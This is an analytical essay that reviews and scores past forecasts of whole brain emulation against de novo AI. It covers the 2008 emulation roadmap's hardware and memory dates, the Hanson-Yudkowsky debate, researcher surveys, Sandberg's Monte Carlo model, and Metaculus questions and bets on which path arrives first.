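With the formula applied correctly, the $1 million dates for levels 4, 5 and 6 become roughly 2026, 2041 and 2052. Level 5 still arrives before 2050, so the mistake doesn't change the mid-century conclusion. The commodity column doesn't have this error, because its formula does give 2042 for $1 million.

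### Scoring the hardware dates

Whether these dates came true depends partly on numerical precision. Scientific computing normally uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, and the Roadrunner figure comes from a 64-bit test. AI chips get much of their speed from using 16-bit numbers, which carry about three significant digits. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic for brain models, but the forecast began with 64-bit operations, so counting 16-bit ones makes it look more accurate than it was.

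In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first supercomputer to pass 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS on the standard 64-bit test. It cost about $600 million, a typical price for such a machine according to Zanichelli and colleagues. If the 2019 date was for a $1 million machine, as labelled, the forecast failed badly, since nobody could buy that 64-bit speed in 2019 at any price. If it was for a machine costing about $100 million, Frontier came three years late at six times the price. That second version did come true at 16 bits. Summit, which Oak Ridge completed in 2018 for about $200 million, could reach roughly 3×10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at mixed 16-bit and 32-bit precision.

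For smaller budgets, the price of an AI chip is a better guide. If an Nvidia H100, which customers began installing in large numbers in 2023, costs about $30,000, then $1 million buys 33, ignoring servers and networking. Each runs at about 6.7×10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS with 32-bit numbers and 10<sup>15</sup> with 16-bit ones, so 33 chips provide about 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS at 32 bits or 3×10<sup>16</sup> at 16 bits. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips cost more and roughly double the 16-bit speed, but barely improve the 32-bit speed.

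| Forecast for 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS | Due | Result at 32 or 64 bits | Result at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercomputer column as labelled, $1 million | 2019 | Missed; unavailable at any price | Missed by a factor of about 60 |
| Same column, whole machine at about $100 million | 2019 | Three years late, at six times the price | Met in 2018 |
| Supercomputer formula, $1 million | 2026 | Short by a factor of about 450 | Short by a factor of 15 to 30 |
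| Commodity formula, $1 million | 2042 | On course for about 2040 | On course for the early 2030s |

The cautious commodity trend has held up well. Its formula implies that $1 million would buy 8×10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS in 2023, and $1 million of H100s provided three times that even at 32-bit precision.

Supercomputer progress slowed after 2008. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, computing per dollar rose about 180-fold in 14 years, or tenfold every 6.2 years instead of every 3.7. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed that supercomputers were improving faster mainly because each new one contained more processors, and they warned that limits on energy, cooling and space might soon end this. On the slower trend, $1 billion would buy the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS of level 5, at 64 bits, in about 2046, so the hardware could still arrive "before mid-century", but only narrowly and only at that budget.

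### Memory fell further behind

A computer also has to hold the state of every synapse while the emulation runs. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory by 2019, enough for level 4, at about 12 cents a gigabyte. Ordinary computer memory cost around $3 to $4 a gigabyte that year, so $1 million bought about 300 terabytes, less than a twentieth of the forecast. They had assumed the price would fall tenfold every 4.8 years, or about 300-fold between 2007 and 2019, but it fell roughly tenfold over the whole period.

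Supercomputers show the same lag in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, an American machine that has 5,400 terabytes of memory and runs at 1.74×10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS. Speed rose about 42,400-fold, but memory rose only 540-fold. El Capitan, a roughly $600 million machine, has less memory than the roadmap expected $1 million to buy five years earlier, although much of that money pays for processors.

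The speed of moving data has improved slowly too. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processor speed has grown by a factor of 3, the speed at which chips read their memory by 1.6, and the speed at which they exchange data by 1.4. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this. They noted that memory capacity was growing faster than access speed and thought emulations might have to run on many small processors, each with its own memory. But they considered processing speed the more serious problem.

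### What the 2025 estimate changed

Zanichelli and colleagues put the needs of a human-scale model at around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The more detailed of their two scenarios divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken for short periods with use. In the data behind it, a neuron costs about 3.5 million operations a second and a synapse 80,000. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total comes to:

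$$8.6\times10^{10} \times 3.5\times10^{6} \;+\; 1.7\times10^{14} \times 8\times10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

Synapses account for 98% of this total, which is about 700 times smaller than the roadmap's figure for level 5, although both describe electrophysiological models. Most of the difference comes from replacing 10,000 compartments per neuron with five. Five may well be too few, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly realistic model could need hundreds. But even 500 compartments would only triple the total if the computation per neuron rose in proportion, because synapses account for so much of it.

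More importantly, the scenario leaves out long-term plasticity, so the model could not form new memories. It would fail the 2008 criteria for a species-generic emulation, which must learn as well as the original species does. The lower figure is for a less capable model, so it is not evidence that emulating a person has become 700 times easier.

At the H100 chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, the detailed scenario would take about 210,000 chips, twice the 100,000 that the AI company xAI first used in its Colossus cluster. Those 100,000 chips have a theoretical peak of over 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS at 16 bits, about seven times the requirement, but they reach that speed only when multiplying large, regular tables of numbers, as they do in training a language model. A brain model consists of scattered small updates instead.

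Even that is optimistic about memory. Suppose each synapse needs 16 bytes and the program reads all of them at every step of a tenth of a millisecond:

$$1.7\times10^{14} \times 16 \times 10^{4} \approx 2.7\times10^{19}\ \text{bytes a second}$$

An H100 can read about 3×10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second from its memory, so a program written this way would need about nine million H100s, and most of them would have almost no arithmetic to do.

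A simulation can reduce computing by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Most synapses are idle at any moment, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such "event-driven" programs could cut the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models are hard to adapt to this method because their voltages change continuously. Intel's Hala Point, an event-driven system, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, which is over 1% of the neurons in a human brain but less than 0.1% of the synapses.

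Schons expects that a human-scale brain model with the simplest possible neurons would run on about 20,000 graphics chips, which would still spend most of their time moving data. Such a machine is expensive, but AI companies own larger ones.

### Attempting an invertebrate

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. They judged that modest computer clusters could already run detailed models of snail, ant and fruit fly brains, and that a complete wiring map of a small brain was entirely feasible.

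*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* was right about computing power and brain mapping. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six *C. elegans* worms, and researchers have since mapped the whole brain of an adult fly. But no one has yet emulated the worm, even though its neurons had been mapped before anyone began trying.

Researchers still lack an adequate record of how the worm's neurons behave. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it can crawl. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second and bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. One analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite suggests that learning a good predictive model of the worm from recordings alone would take almost ten times as much data as exists.

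Sandberg and Bostrom knew about this gap. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they wrote that *C. elegans* still lacked detailed electrical measurements, probably because its neurons are so small, and suggested that an animal with bigger neurons might be easier. So their claim is correct if "attempting" means starting work, but it was a poor guide to whether the attempt would succeed.

### Computing, money and data

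Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that if emulation went ahead, the most likely limits on large models would be computing power and money for automated scanning and processing facilities. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet for the newer report, instead lists a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms.

The roadmap's cost estimates have held up better than its computing estimates. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and another $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread. Schons now thinks that better microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI tracing could cut the total to about $100 million and the time to five years, but nobody has yet done it at that price. A human brain is over a thousand times larger than a mouse's. *State of Brain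 Emulation 2025 at a glance* budgets $100 billion for a human connectome, or about $1 a neuron, which the field has yet to achieve. Imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes running in parallel.

More funding would not provide all the data, however. No one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that this will never be possible for a human brain. Researchers building a human emulation would have to infer how each neuron and synapse behaves from its structure and chemistry, which was one of the roadmap's first-phase milestones. In a step toward this, Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of the mouse cortex. That result covers only one kind of tissue, and a working model needs many properties besides synaptic strength.

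Sandberg and Bostrom listed this inference among their main uncertainties, but they ranked computing power above it as a likely limit. They also warned that extra funding helps less when the shortage is of understanding rather than machines. The cheap hardware has since arrived, more or less on the slower of their two schedules, but emulation has benefited little from it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which discusses the 2025 report, still puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

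## Arguments about which path would finish first

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation was feasible but didn't predict that it would come first. They named AI as a technology that might overtake it. Other writers did predict which would come first.

Robin Hanson was the main advocate of the view that emulation would come first, though the strength of his claim varied. In the 1994 essay, he mostly asked what would follow if uploads came first, but he also called that scenario "rather likely". In a 2008 blog post, he described a world with emulations and no other machine intelligence, which he said he assumed for the sake of argument. By 2011 he was calling emulation the most likely way for the content of human heads to end up in silicon. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of emulations, starts from the premise that they will bring the next change on the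 scale of farming or industry.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took emulation seriously but thought it "fairly likely" that even if emulation progressed swiftly, "artificial intelligence will nevertheless be first to cross the finishing line" (quoted in Chen, *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, 2023).

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was more dismissive. He thought copying the brain appealed to people who wanted to build a mind without first working out what intelligence is. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 blog posts and the transcript of their 2011 live debate. They mainly debated how suddenly AI might improve itself, but they repeatedly returned to how much a designer would have to discover to build a mind from scratch.

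### How far AI had to go

Hanson argued in 1994 that because the brain is among the most complex systems known, designing an equally capable mind may be one of the hardest design tasks people face. Computers keep getting cheaper, so machines as powerful as a brain may exist well before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence. It could then be easier to copy a program that already works, the brain's, than to write a new one.

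All of this depends on AI being hard. To estimate how hard, Hanson later asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human ability. In *The Age of Em* he reported that they typically answered 5 to 10% and had seen little acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several.

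He expected slow progress because he thought a mind consists mostly of content, the huge stock of facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated. In the 2011 debate he compared a mind to New York. The city's layout has plenty of flaws, but a better-planned city in the desert wouldn't draw many people away, because New York is good for the thousands of particular things people do there. He added that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most AI successes had come when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods with more computing power.

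Yudkowsky thought that architecture mattered far more. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk by his account, and its 30,000 or so genes have to build the whole body. He concluded that the brain probably doesn't embody a thousand deep principles. He guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights", each about as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson had already objected in 2008 that anyone relying on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI requires, and he didn't find the field's record encouraging.

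Hanson's survey of subfields failed because a single method, training very large neural networks on text, improved translation, programming and mathematics together. A forecaster can't predict that by averaging the past speeds of separate subfields. The survey also had the same weakness as Kurzweil's claims about brain science, since a researcher can't tell that a field has come 5% of the way without knowing the total distance.

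The dispute about insights is harder to settle. A list of the big ideas behind language models might have five entries or twenty, depending on what counts as big. Either number is close to Yudkowsky's guess, and the premise that general ability needs a great many separate insights looks wrong. But language models also needed thousands of small engineering improvements, as Hanson would have predicted. Yudkowsky also meant insights into the nature of intelligence, and the builders of language models mostly did without those.

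In 2008 Yudkowsky listed five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding it. The first was to calculate how many operations a second the brain performs, raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer that fast, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. He rejected this method, but apart from leaving out the training data, it fairly describes how AI companies later succeeded. The only methods on the list that he conceded would eventually work were duplicating a brain and rerunning evolution.

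Hanson made a similar mistake that year when he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He has a partial defence, because the text that language models learn from isn't raw in the way a camera feed is. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby learns from raw data, Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot through their genes and their parents, and that an AI would need some way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Text turned out to provide one, because people had already written down a large share of what they know, and copying their writing costs far less than scanning their brains. Hanson's premise that AI would need to inherit human content has held up rather well, but it ended up favouring AI over emulation.

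*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion from 2014, gave some reason to think that a search by computer could replace much of the insight. In it, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered Bostrom's estimate that rerunning evolution on computers would take 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> FLOPS sustained for a year. Christiano thought $500 billion might buy about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS. But he pointed out that evolution tests whole organisms, while the standard way of training neural networks works out how to adjust every parameter at once, which might reduce the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. Better ways of judging each candidate might reduce it by another five. He put the chance that such a project was already tractable, given a clean theory of evolution, at more than 1%.

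### Copying a system nobody understands

Hanson's other main premise was that moving existing software to a new machine takes much less insight than writing it again. Yudkowsky disputed this on a mailing list in 2007, asking whether anyone had ever *first* reproduced a useful biological effect by copying low-level biology without knowing why it worked. Cars don't reproduce the biochemistry of horses, he wrote, and sonar doesn't reproduce that of bats. Engineers first understood the effect they wanted and then designed backwards from it.

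Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, admitted that he knew of no important cases of people copying complex biological systems and that this should give people pause. But he said people often copy complex non-biological systems when they care mainly about inputs and outputs. They record music, move software between machines, and reverse-engineer devices whose designs they don't fully understand. He thought horses and bats were poor comparisons because nobody had wanted to reproduce their computations.

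Recorded music is a weak example, since a recording repeats one performance and can't respond to anything new. Software is a better example, but porting it requires knowing the language it was written in, as Hanson himself had said in 1994. Emulating a brain similarly requires knowing how its cells and synapses behave, which neuroscientists still haven't worked out even for the worm. Hanson seems to have underestimated how long this work would take.

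In the discussion thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter compared emulation to the Moon landing as it looked in about 1962, when the remaining work was mostly scaling up. The comparison makes emulation seem closer than it was. Both superpowers had put people into orbit by 1962, but at the time of the thread there was no working emulation of any animal to scale up from.

De novo AI arrived before any copied brain, as Yudkowsky's historical pattern suggested. His explanation for the pattern fits less well. He argued that people building a flying machine need the concept of aerodynamic lift to see how something unlike a bird could fly. Engineers built language models without copying a brain first, but they had no equivalent theory, and the people who train the models can't explain in detail how the models do what they do.

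The two also disagreed about what would happen after a successful emulation. Hanson expected the first emulations to be wastefully detailed, and thought engineers could cut their cost by several orders of magnitude by trying many shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI. Carl Shulman, who joined the 2008 debate, suspected that emulated researchers could build a superhuman AI within a month if they could study for a subjective century in eight hours and then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than people. If Yudkowsky or Shulman was right, emulation might come first but stay ahead only briefly. Bostrom also took this second transition, from emulation to AI, seriously. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading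 group, it left him unsure whether emulation first would be safer overall.

### Which path would give more warning

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that emulation depended more on technology and less on theory than AI did. He thought engineers could achieve the necessary scanning, translation and computing through incremental progress around the middle of the century. Outsiders can watch that kind of progress, so he expected emulation to give clearer warning signs than AI. He was willing to rule out emulation within about fifteen years because several of the necessary tools didn't exist. He was less confident about ruling out AI, because he thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon have the right idea and write a self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer.

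Bostrom noted that even for emulation, the amount of warning depends on which of the three technologies arrives last. Hanson discussed each case in the 2011 debate. If computing comes last, the first emulations are too expensive to have a large effect, then get cheaper over time. If scanning comes last, a big consortium can form to pay for the final scan once the price falls far enough, so the arrival isn't much of a surprise. The worrying case is cell modelling coming last, because nobody can predict when researchers will solve it. By then the scans may already exist and computers may be cheap, so the first group to succeed could immediately run a great many fast copies. Hanson thought this last case relatively unlikely and expected computing to be the expensive part.

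That guess looks wrong now. In 2026 the main shortage is data about how neurons behave, which is a modelling problem, while computing power is much closer to what an emulation would need. The sudden scenario still requires cheaper computers, because even one human-scale model would occupy a very large cluster of graphics chips.

Bostrom's claims about emulation have held up well. His fifteen years end in 2029, no human emulation is close, and anyone could have seen this from the state of the tools. His claims about AI have held up less well. Companies built language models in public over several years, on larger and larger clusters of chips, and each generation was visibly better than the last. The models didn't come from one person's sudden idea on a personal computer. Hanson was right to doubt, as he always had, that a small team in a basement could leap ahead of everyone else.

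However, warning signs only help people who recognize them. When Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, he also said he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. OpenAI had already released GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. In hindsight, GPT-2 was one of the clearest signs available, but it would have been easy to see it as modest progress in one subfield.

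### Overtaking and the abrupt jump

Bostrom expected AI to arrive first even if emulation research advanced quickly, because that research would also help people build AI. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how its parts process information. Well before they understand every part, they may know enough to build a brain-inspired AI from the parts they do understand. Such an AI wouldn't need anyone's memories or personality, or even most of the brain's regions. The closer an emulation project gets to finishing, the more useful its results are for building AI.

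The argument works only if an unfinished emulation is useful, and Hanson thought it mostly wouldn't be. In 1994 he expected that models with some detail wrong, such as the hormones that regulate emotion, would go mad. In 2011 he said that emulation has a sharp threshold, below which the model doesn't work and above which it works as well as a person. He compared it to a signal from aliens, which is noise until someone cracks the code and then reveals many technological secrets. Yudkowsky agreed about the threshold and compared it to dialling a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't get you 90% of the person.

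Katja Grace of AI Impacts raised the same possibility in 2014, when she ran the reading group on Bostrom's book. She wrote that technology nearly always improves fairly smoothly, but that emulation might be an exception because people would in effect be "stealing" a finished technology instead of designing it. She compared this to an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology locked in a box nearby. People could get better at picking locks for years without getting any nanotechnology, then get all of it at once when they opened the box.

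Christiano agreed that emulation was unusually likely to bring a big jump, and he found the lock comparison apt in a way. But he pointed out that there is more of a continuum between learning a few principles from the brain and copying it in full detail. Better understanding of the brain could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular features of human thought, or supply principles for other kinds of AI. He concluded that emulation was somewhat unlikely, because AI progress would speed up as people learned more from the brain. This is close to Bostrom's overtaking argument, with the added point that it weakens the case for a jump. He thought a jump was most plausible if neuroscience stayed very poor while brain imaging and computing became very good.

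Grace replied that copying would still account for much of the work across most of that range, so she would still expect a jump. She compared copying to a set of locked boxes that people could use once they had opened enough of them and understood enough about the contents. She added that anything people copied from an animal by careful replication should arrive abruptly. She couldn't think of anything else people tried to copy that way, which she called "perhaps telling". Yudkowsky's challenge on the mailing list had been based on the same lack of examples.

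The disagreement depends on how useful a partial emulation would be for building AI. If it would be very useful, AI built from partial results would probably arrive before a complete emulation, which would then add little that is new. If it would be almost useless, this argument fails, and completing an emulation could produce a large jump in capability. Someone could believe that partial results would help AI a little and still expect a jump, but it would be odd to be confident in both.

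AI did finish ahead of emulation, so Bostrom was right about the order. He deserves little credit for the mechanism, because nobody built language models from partial emulations. The models' networks borrow some general ideas from neuroscience, but most of those ideas are older than any large brain map. Kurzweil similarly deserves credit for his date but not much for his mechanism. Strictly, Bostrom's argument was about what would happen if emulation progressed swiftly. That hasn't happened, so the record is hardly a test of his argument.

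The abrupt jump Hanson predicts is also untested. Existing models of worm and fly brains haven't produced anything like general intelligence. That fits his threshold, but one would expect the same from small brains and crude models even without a threshold. A partial model of a mouse brain would be a better test. If engineers could use its parts to improve AI systems while the model still failed to behave like a mouse, that would support Bostrom and Christiano. If the model was useless until it suddenly worked, that would support Hanson and Grace.

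## Surveys and probability models of the order of arrival

Most people who argued about the order of arrival offered nothing more exact than phrases like "fairly likely", which can't be scored against what happened. The numerical estimates come from a survey of AI researchers, a simulation model, a couple of bets and some public forecasting questions. The bets and forecasting questions are directly about which path comes first, but readers have to infer an order from the survey and the model.

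### What AI researchers thought would help

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Asked | Replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) |
| Participants in two 2012 Oxford conferences on human-level AI and its impacts | 111 | 72 (65%) |
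| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) |

Survey respondents chose which research approaches they thought might contribute most to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of these respondents, 29% chose whole brain emulation, 40% chose artificial neural networks, and 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, which studies brains through mathematical models. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%.

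The overall figure of 29% combines groups that answered very differently. Among respondents from the Oxford conferences, 46% chose emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did. The Oxford group made up 42% of the respondents but supplied about 33 of the roughly 49 votes for emulation, or two-thirds. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI are not typical AI researchers, so the overall figure mostly reflects whom Müller and Bostrom asked and who responded.

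Even with a perfect sample, these shares wouldn't be a forecast of which path comes first. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and the shares add up to more than 400%. Someone who agreed with Bostrom that emulation research would help people build brain-inspired AI could have chosen emulation for that reason, while expecting the AI to arrive first. The list also separated faster hardware (37%), large datasets (36%) and neural networks, but language models turned out to need all three.

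The median respondent to the survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, but those dates covered every route, including emulation.

### A model made of guesses

Sandberg later tried to turn the 2008 roadmap's uncertainties into a probability distribution. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 imaginary futures. A Monte Carlo model is one that draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and counts how often each result comes up. Each future came from these draws:

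1. The level of biological detail an emulation needs. The draws centre on the roadmap's electrophysiological level, with a standard deviation of one level, and each level implies a computing requirement.
2. The project's budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. The future growth of computing power per dollar. Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens out, to a random resample of historical data.
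4. The year when serious work on brain-scale scanning begins, at some point in the next 30 years.
5. The time scanning then takes, typically about ten years, and the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. The second is far more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing. Emulation then arrives when the slowest of the three requirements does:

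$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that one draw requires 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS and sets a budget of $100 million, so each dollar must buy 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS. If computers reach that price-performance in 2055, scanning works by 2040 and the neuroscience is done by 2062, emulation arrives in 2062. Finishing the neuroscience 20 years sooner would bring that date forward by only seven years, because the computers would not be affordable until 2055.

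In the main version, an emulation arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of the successful futures, before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half, and before 2080 in three-quarters.

The 50% chance of an emulation by 2064 applies only to the successful futures. In the other 20% of futures, computing power levels off before it can support an emulation, and including them lowers the chance to 40%. Both figures assume that the neuroscience problem has a solution, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability that it doesn't.

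The results also depend heavily on how the computing trend is extended. With an older dataset, the median among successful futures moves earlier, to 2059, but 51% of futures now fail, so the overall chance of an emulation by 2059 is about 25%. Comparing the medians alone would make the older data look more favourable to emulation. Even in the main version, the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

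In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected that the model made the cost of computing approach an absolute floor by about 2040. The later version of the paper he criticised includes a run that uses a plain exponential with no floor, which moves the median to 2115. The date is later because a single exponential fitted to the whole record follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve for computing costs, which has nothing to do with brains, therefore shifts the median by about half a century.

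Sandberg wrote that the model mostly combined his own guesses. It is probably most useful for showing which guesses matter. Hardware arrives last in 56% of the model's futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the older dataset, neuroscience arrives last in 51%. Hanson had thought it relatively unlikely that cell modelling would come last, but the model does not support that view. When cell modelling does come last, $1 million is sometimes enough to run billions of emulations from the start.

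The model doesn't include AI, so it can't give an order of arrival by itself, but combining it with the survey gives a crude one. One can draw a date from Sandberg's main distribution, failures included, and another independently from the survey's, which is taken to give a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075. With linear interpolation between the published percentiles, emulation comes first in about a fifth of the pairs. The two dates aren't independent, because cheap computing helps both paths, and the survey's dates already include emulation. Still, someone in 2014 who trusted both sources would have had little reason to think emulation was more likely to come first.

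### How the 2064 date got attached to the roadmap

In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods. It attributes to the 2008 roadmap an estimate of about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. The roadmap's dates are for when the hardware for each level of detail becomes affordable. The 2064 figure comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper, where it is the median arrival date if emulation ever arrives. The RAND report omits that condition and doesn't list the 2014 paper in its references.

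The RAND text makes one researcher's guesses look like the finding of a specialist workshop. It is unclear whether a language model or a person made this mistake. Language models drafted most of the text, and Sarma and colleagues say that the drafts sometimes cited the wrong version of a paper, and that each of them checked every reference before publication.

### Bets and forecasting questions

Hanson made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox that emulations, or machines closely derived from them, will dominate first. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in an American stock index fund at the time of the bet is then worth. Someone betting to make money would take Hanson's side only if they put the chance at 50% or more, so the bet is a much firmer statement than most of what Hanson wrote on the subject.

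However, the bet resolves when non-biological minds of at least human level control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson could therefore win if emulations arrived second but spread faster.

Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), also listed as *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, has let anyone forecast the order directly since November 2016. It resolves as yes if a working, lasting and sane emulated human comes before any other digital entity that equals or surpasses "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". Originally, it would have resolved as no if neither had arrived by 2060, but an edit in October 2018 changed that outcome to "ambiguous". Under the old rule, a forecaster who expected neither technology by 2060 should have given a low probability even if they thought emulation was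 ahead, so forecasts from before and after the edit aren't quite comparable.

The Metaculus forecast stood at 2% in October 2024. A year later it was 1.3% and then 1%, with 434 participants. All three forecasts were made well after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when the question was nearly settled, so they are weak evidence of what people believed in 2016. A related question, on whether mind uploading will happen before human-level AI, was also at 1%. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked about another of Hanson's bets on emulation against de novo AI, and in October 2024 the 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

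In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073 as of October 2025, close to the 2020 forecast for general AI.

A small play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053*, stood at 38%. The market only counts if no other human-level AI exists by 2053, a condition that removes emulation's main competitor, so its price is not a forecast of which will arrive first. In the comments, Daniel Eth, who had argued in 2017 for getting emulation first, reported having become much more pessimistic. Eth gave emulation about a 3% chance of coming first at all, and about a 1% chance of doing so by 2053. With a 40% chance that no other human-level AI arrives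 by then, Eth's figure for the market was 1% divided by 40%, or 2.5%. This is far below the market price, on which very little play money had been bet.

### Dates people give now

Schons optimistically guesses that a human brain model could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. Someone would first have to emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, which Schons thinks is possible in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might then follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, though it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

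| Forecast of a human emulation | Central date | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg, main version, if it ever arrives | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Sandberg, exponential growth in computing | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 (middle half) |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, if all goes well | 20 to 50 years later |

Adding Schons's 20 to 50 years gives roughly the late 2060s to the late 2090s, so most of these forecasts overlap. The overlap is weaker support than it seems because the forecasters have read much of the same work.

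*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, accepts Schons's dates for emulation and expects general AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, which leaves almost no overlap between the two. The memo also estimates how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI took over the research. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and someone has to scan and test at least one mouse before risking a human brain. The memo allows 3 to 12 months for learning the rules the cells follow, 2 to 4 for the mouse and 2 to 4 for the human scan, or 7 to 20 months if the steps are done one after another. Schons doubts that AI can speed up every stage of such a long physical process. But if the memo is even roughly right, the dates in the table are too late in any world where AI becomes superintelligent, though emulation would still come after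 general AI.

### Scoring a forecast of the order

One standard way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated chance that emulation comes first | Penalty if it doesn't | Penalty if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

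If emulation isn't first, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance gets a squared-error penalty more than six times that of one who gave it 10%. That ratio greatly overstates the evidence that the second forecaster is better. The first gave a probability of 0.75 that emulation would not be first and the second gave 0.9, so the outcome favours the second by a ratio of only 1.2. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now lean about 55 to 45 towards the second. Ten independent events of the same kind would move that to about 86 to 14, but human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once.

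The evidence favors a 10% forecast over the 50% forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, which counts against the 50% forecast but falls well short of refuting it. Hanson's reasons for expecting emulation are more useful to examine than the number, because one can check them separately, and several have held up badly.

The date of a forecast also matters. A 1% forecast made in 2025 would get a penalty of 0.0001, but the forecaster would already have seen what language models could do. Metaculus partly corrects for this by averaging points over a question's lifetime, which rewards people who were right early.

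Forecasts also depend on how "human-level" is defined. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Metaculus question is ambiguous because its rule says "most or all". The same RAND report cites a test of ten broad mental abilities on which GPT-5, a 2025 language model since overtaken, scored 57% of the level of a well-educated adult, with serious gaps in long-term memory. A judge who reads the rule as "most" might already resolve the question against emulation, while one who reads it as "all" could leave it open for years.

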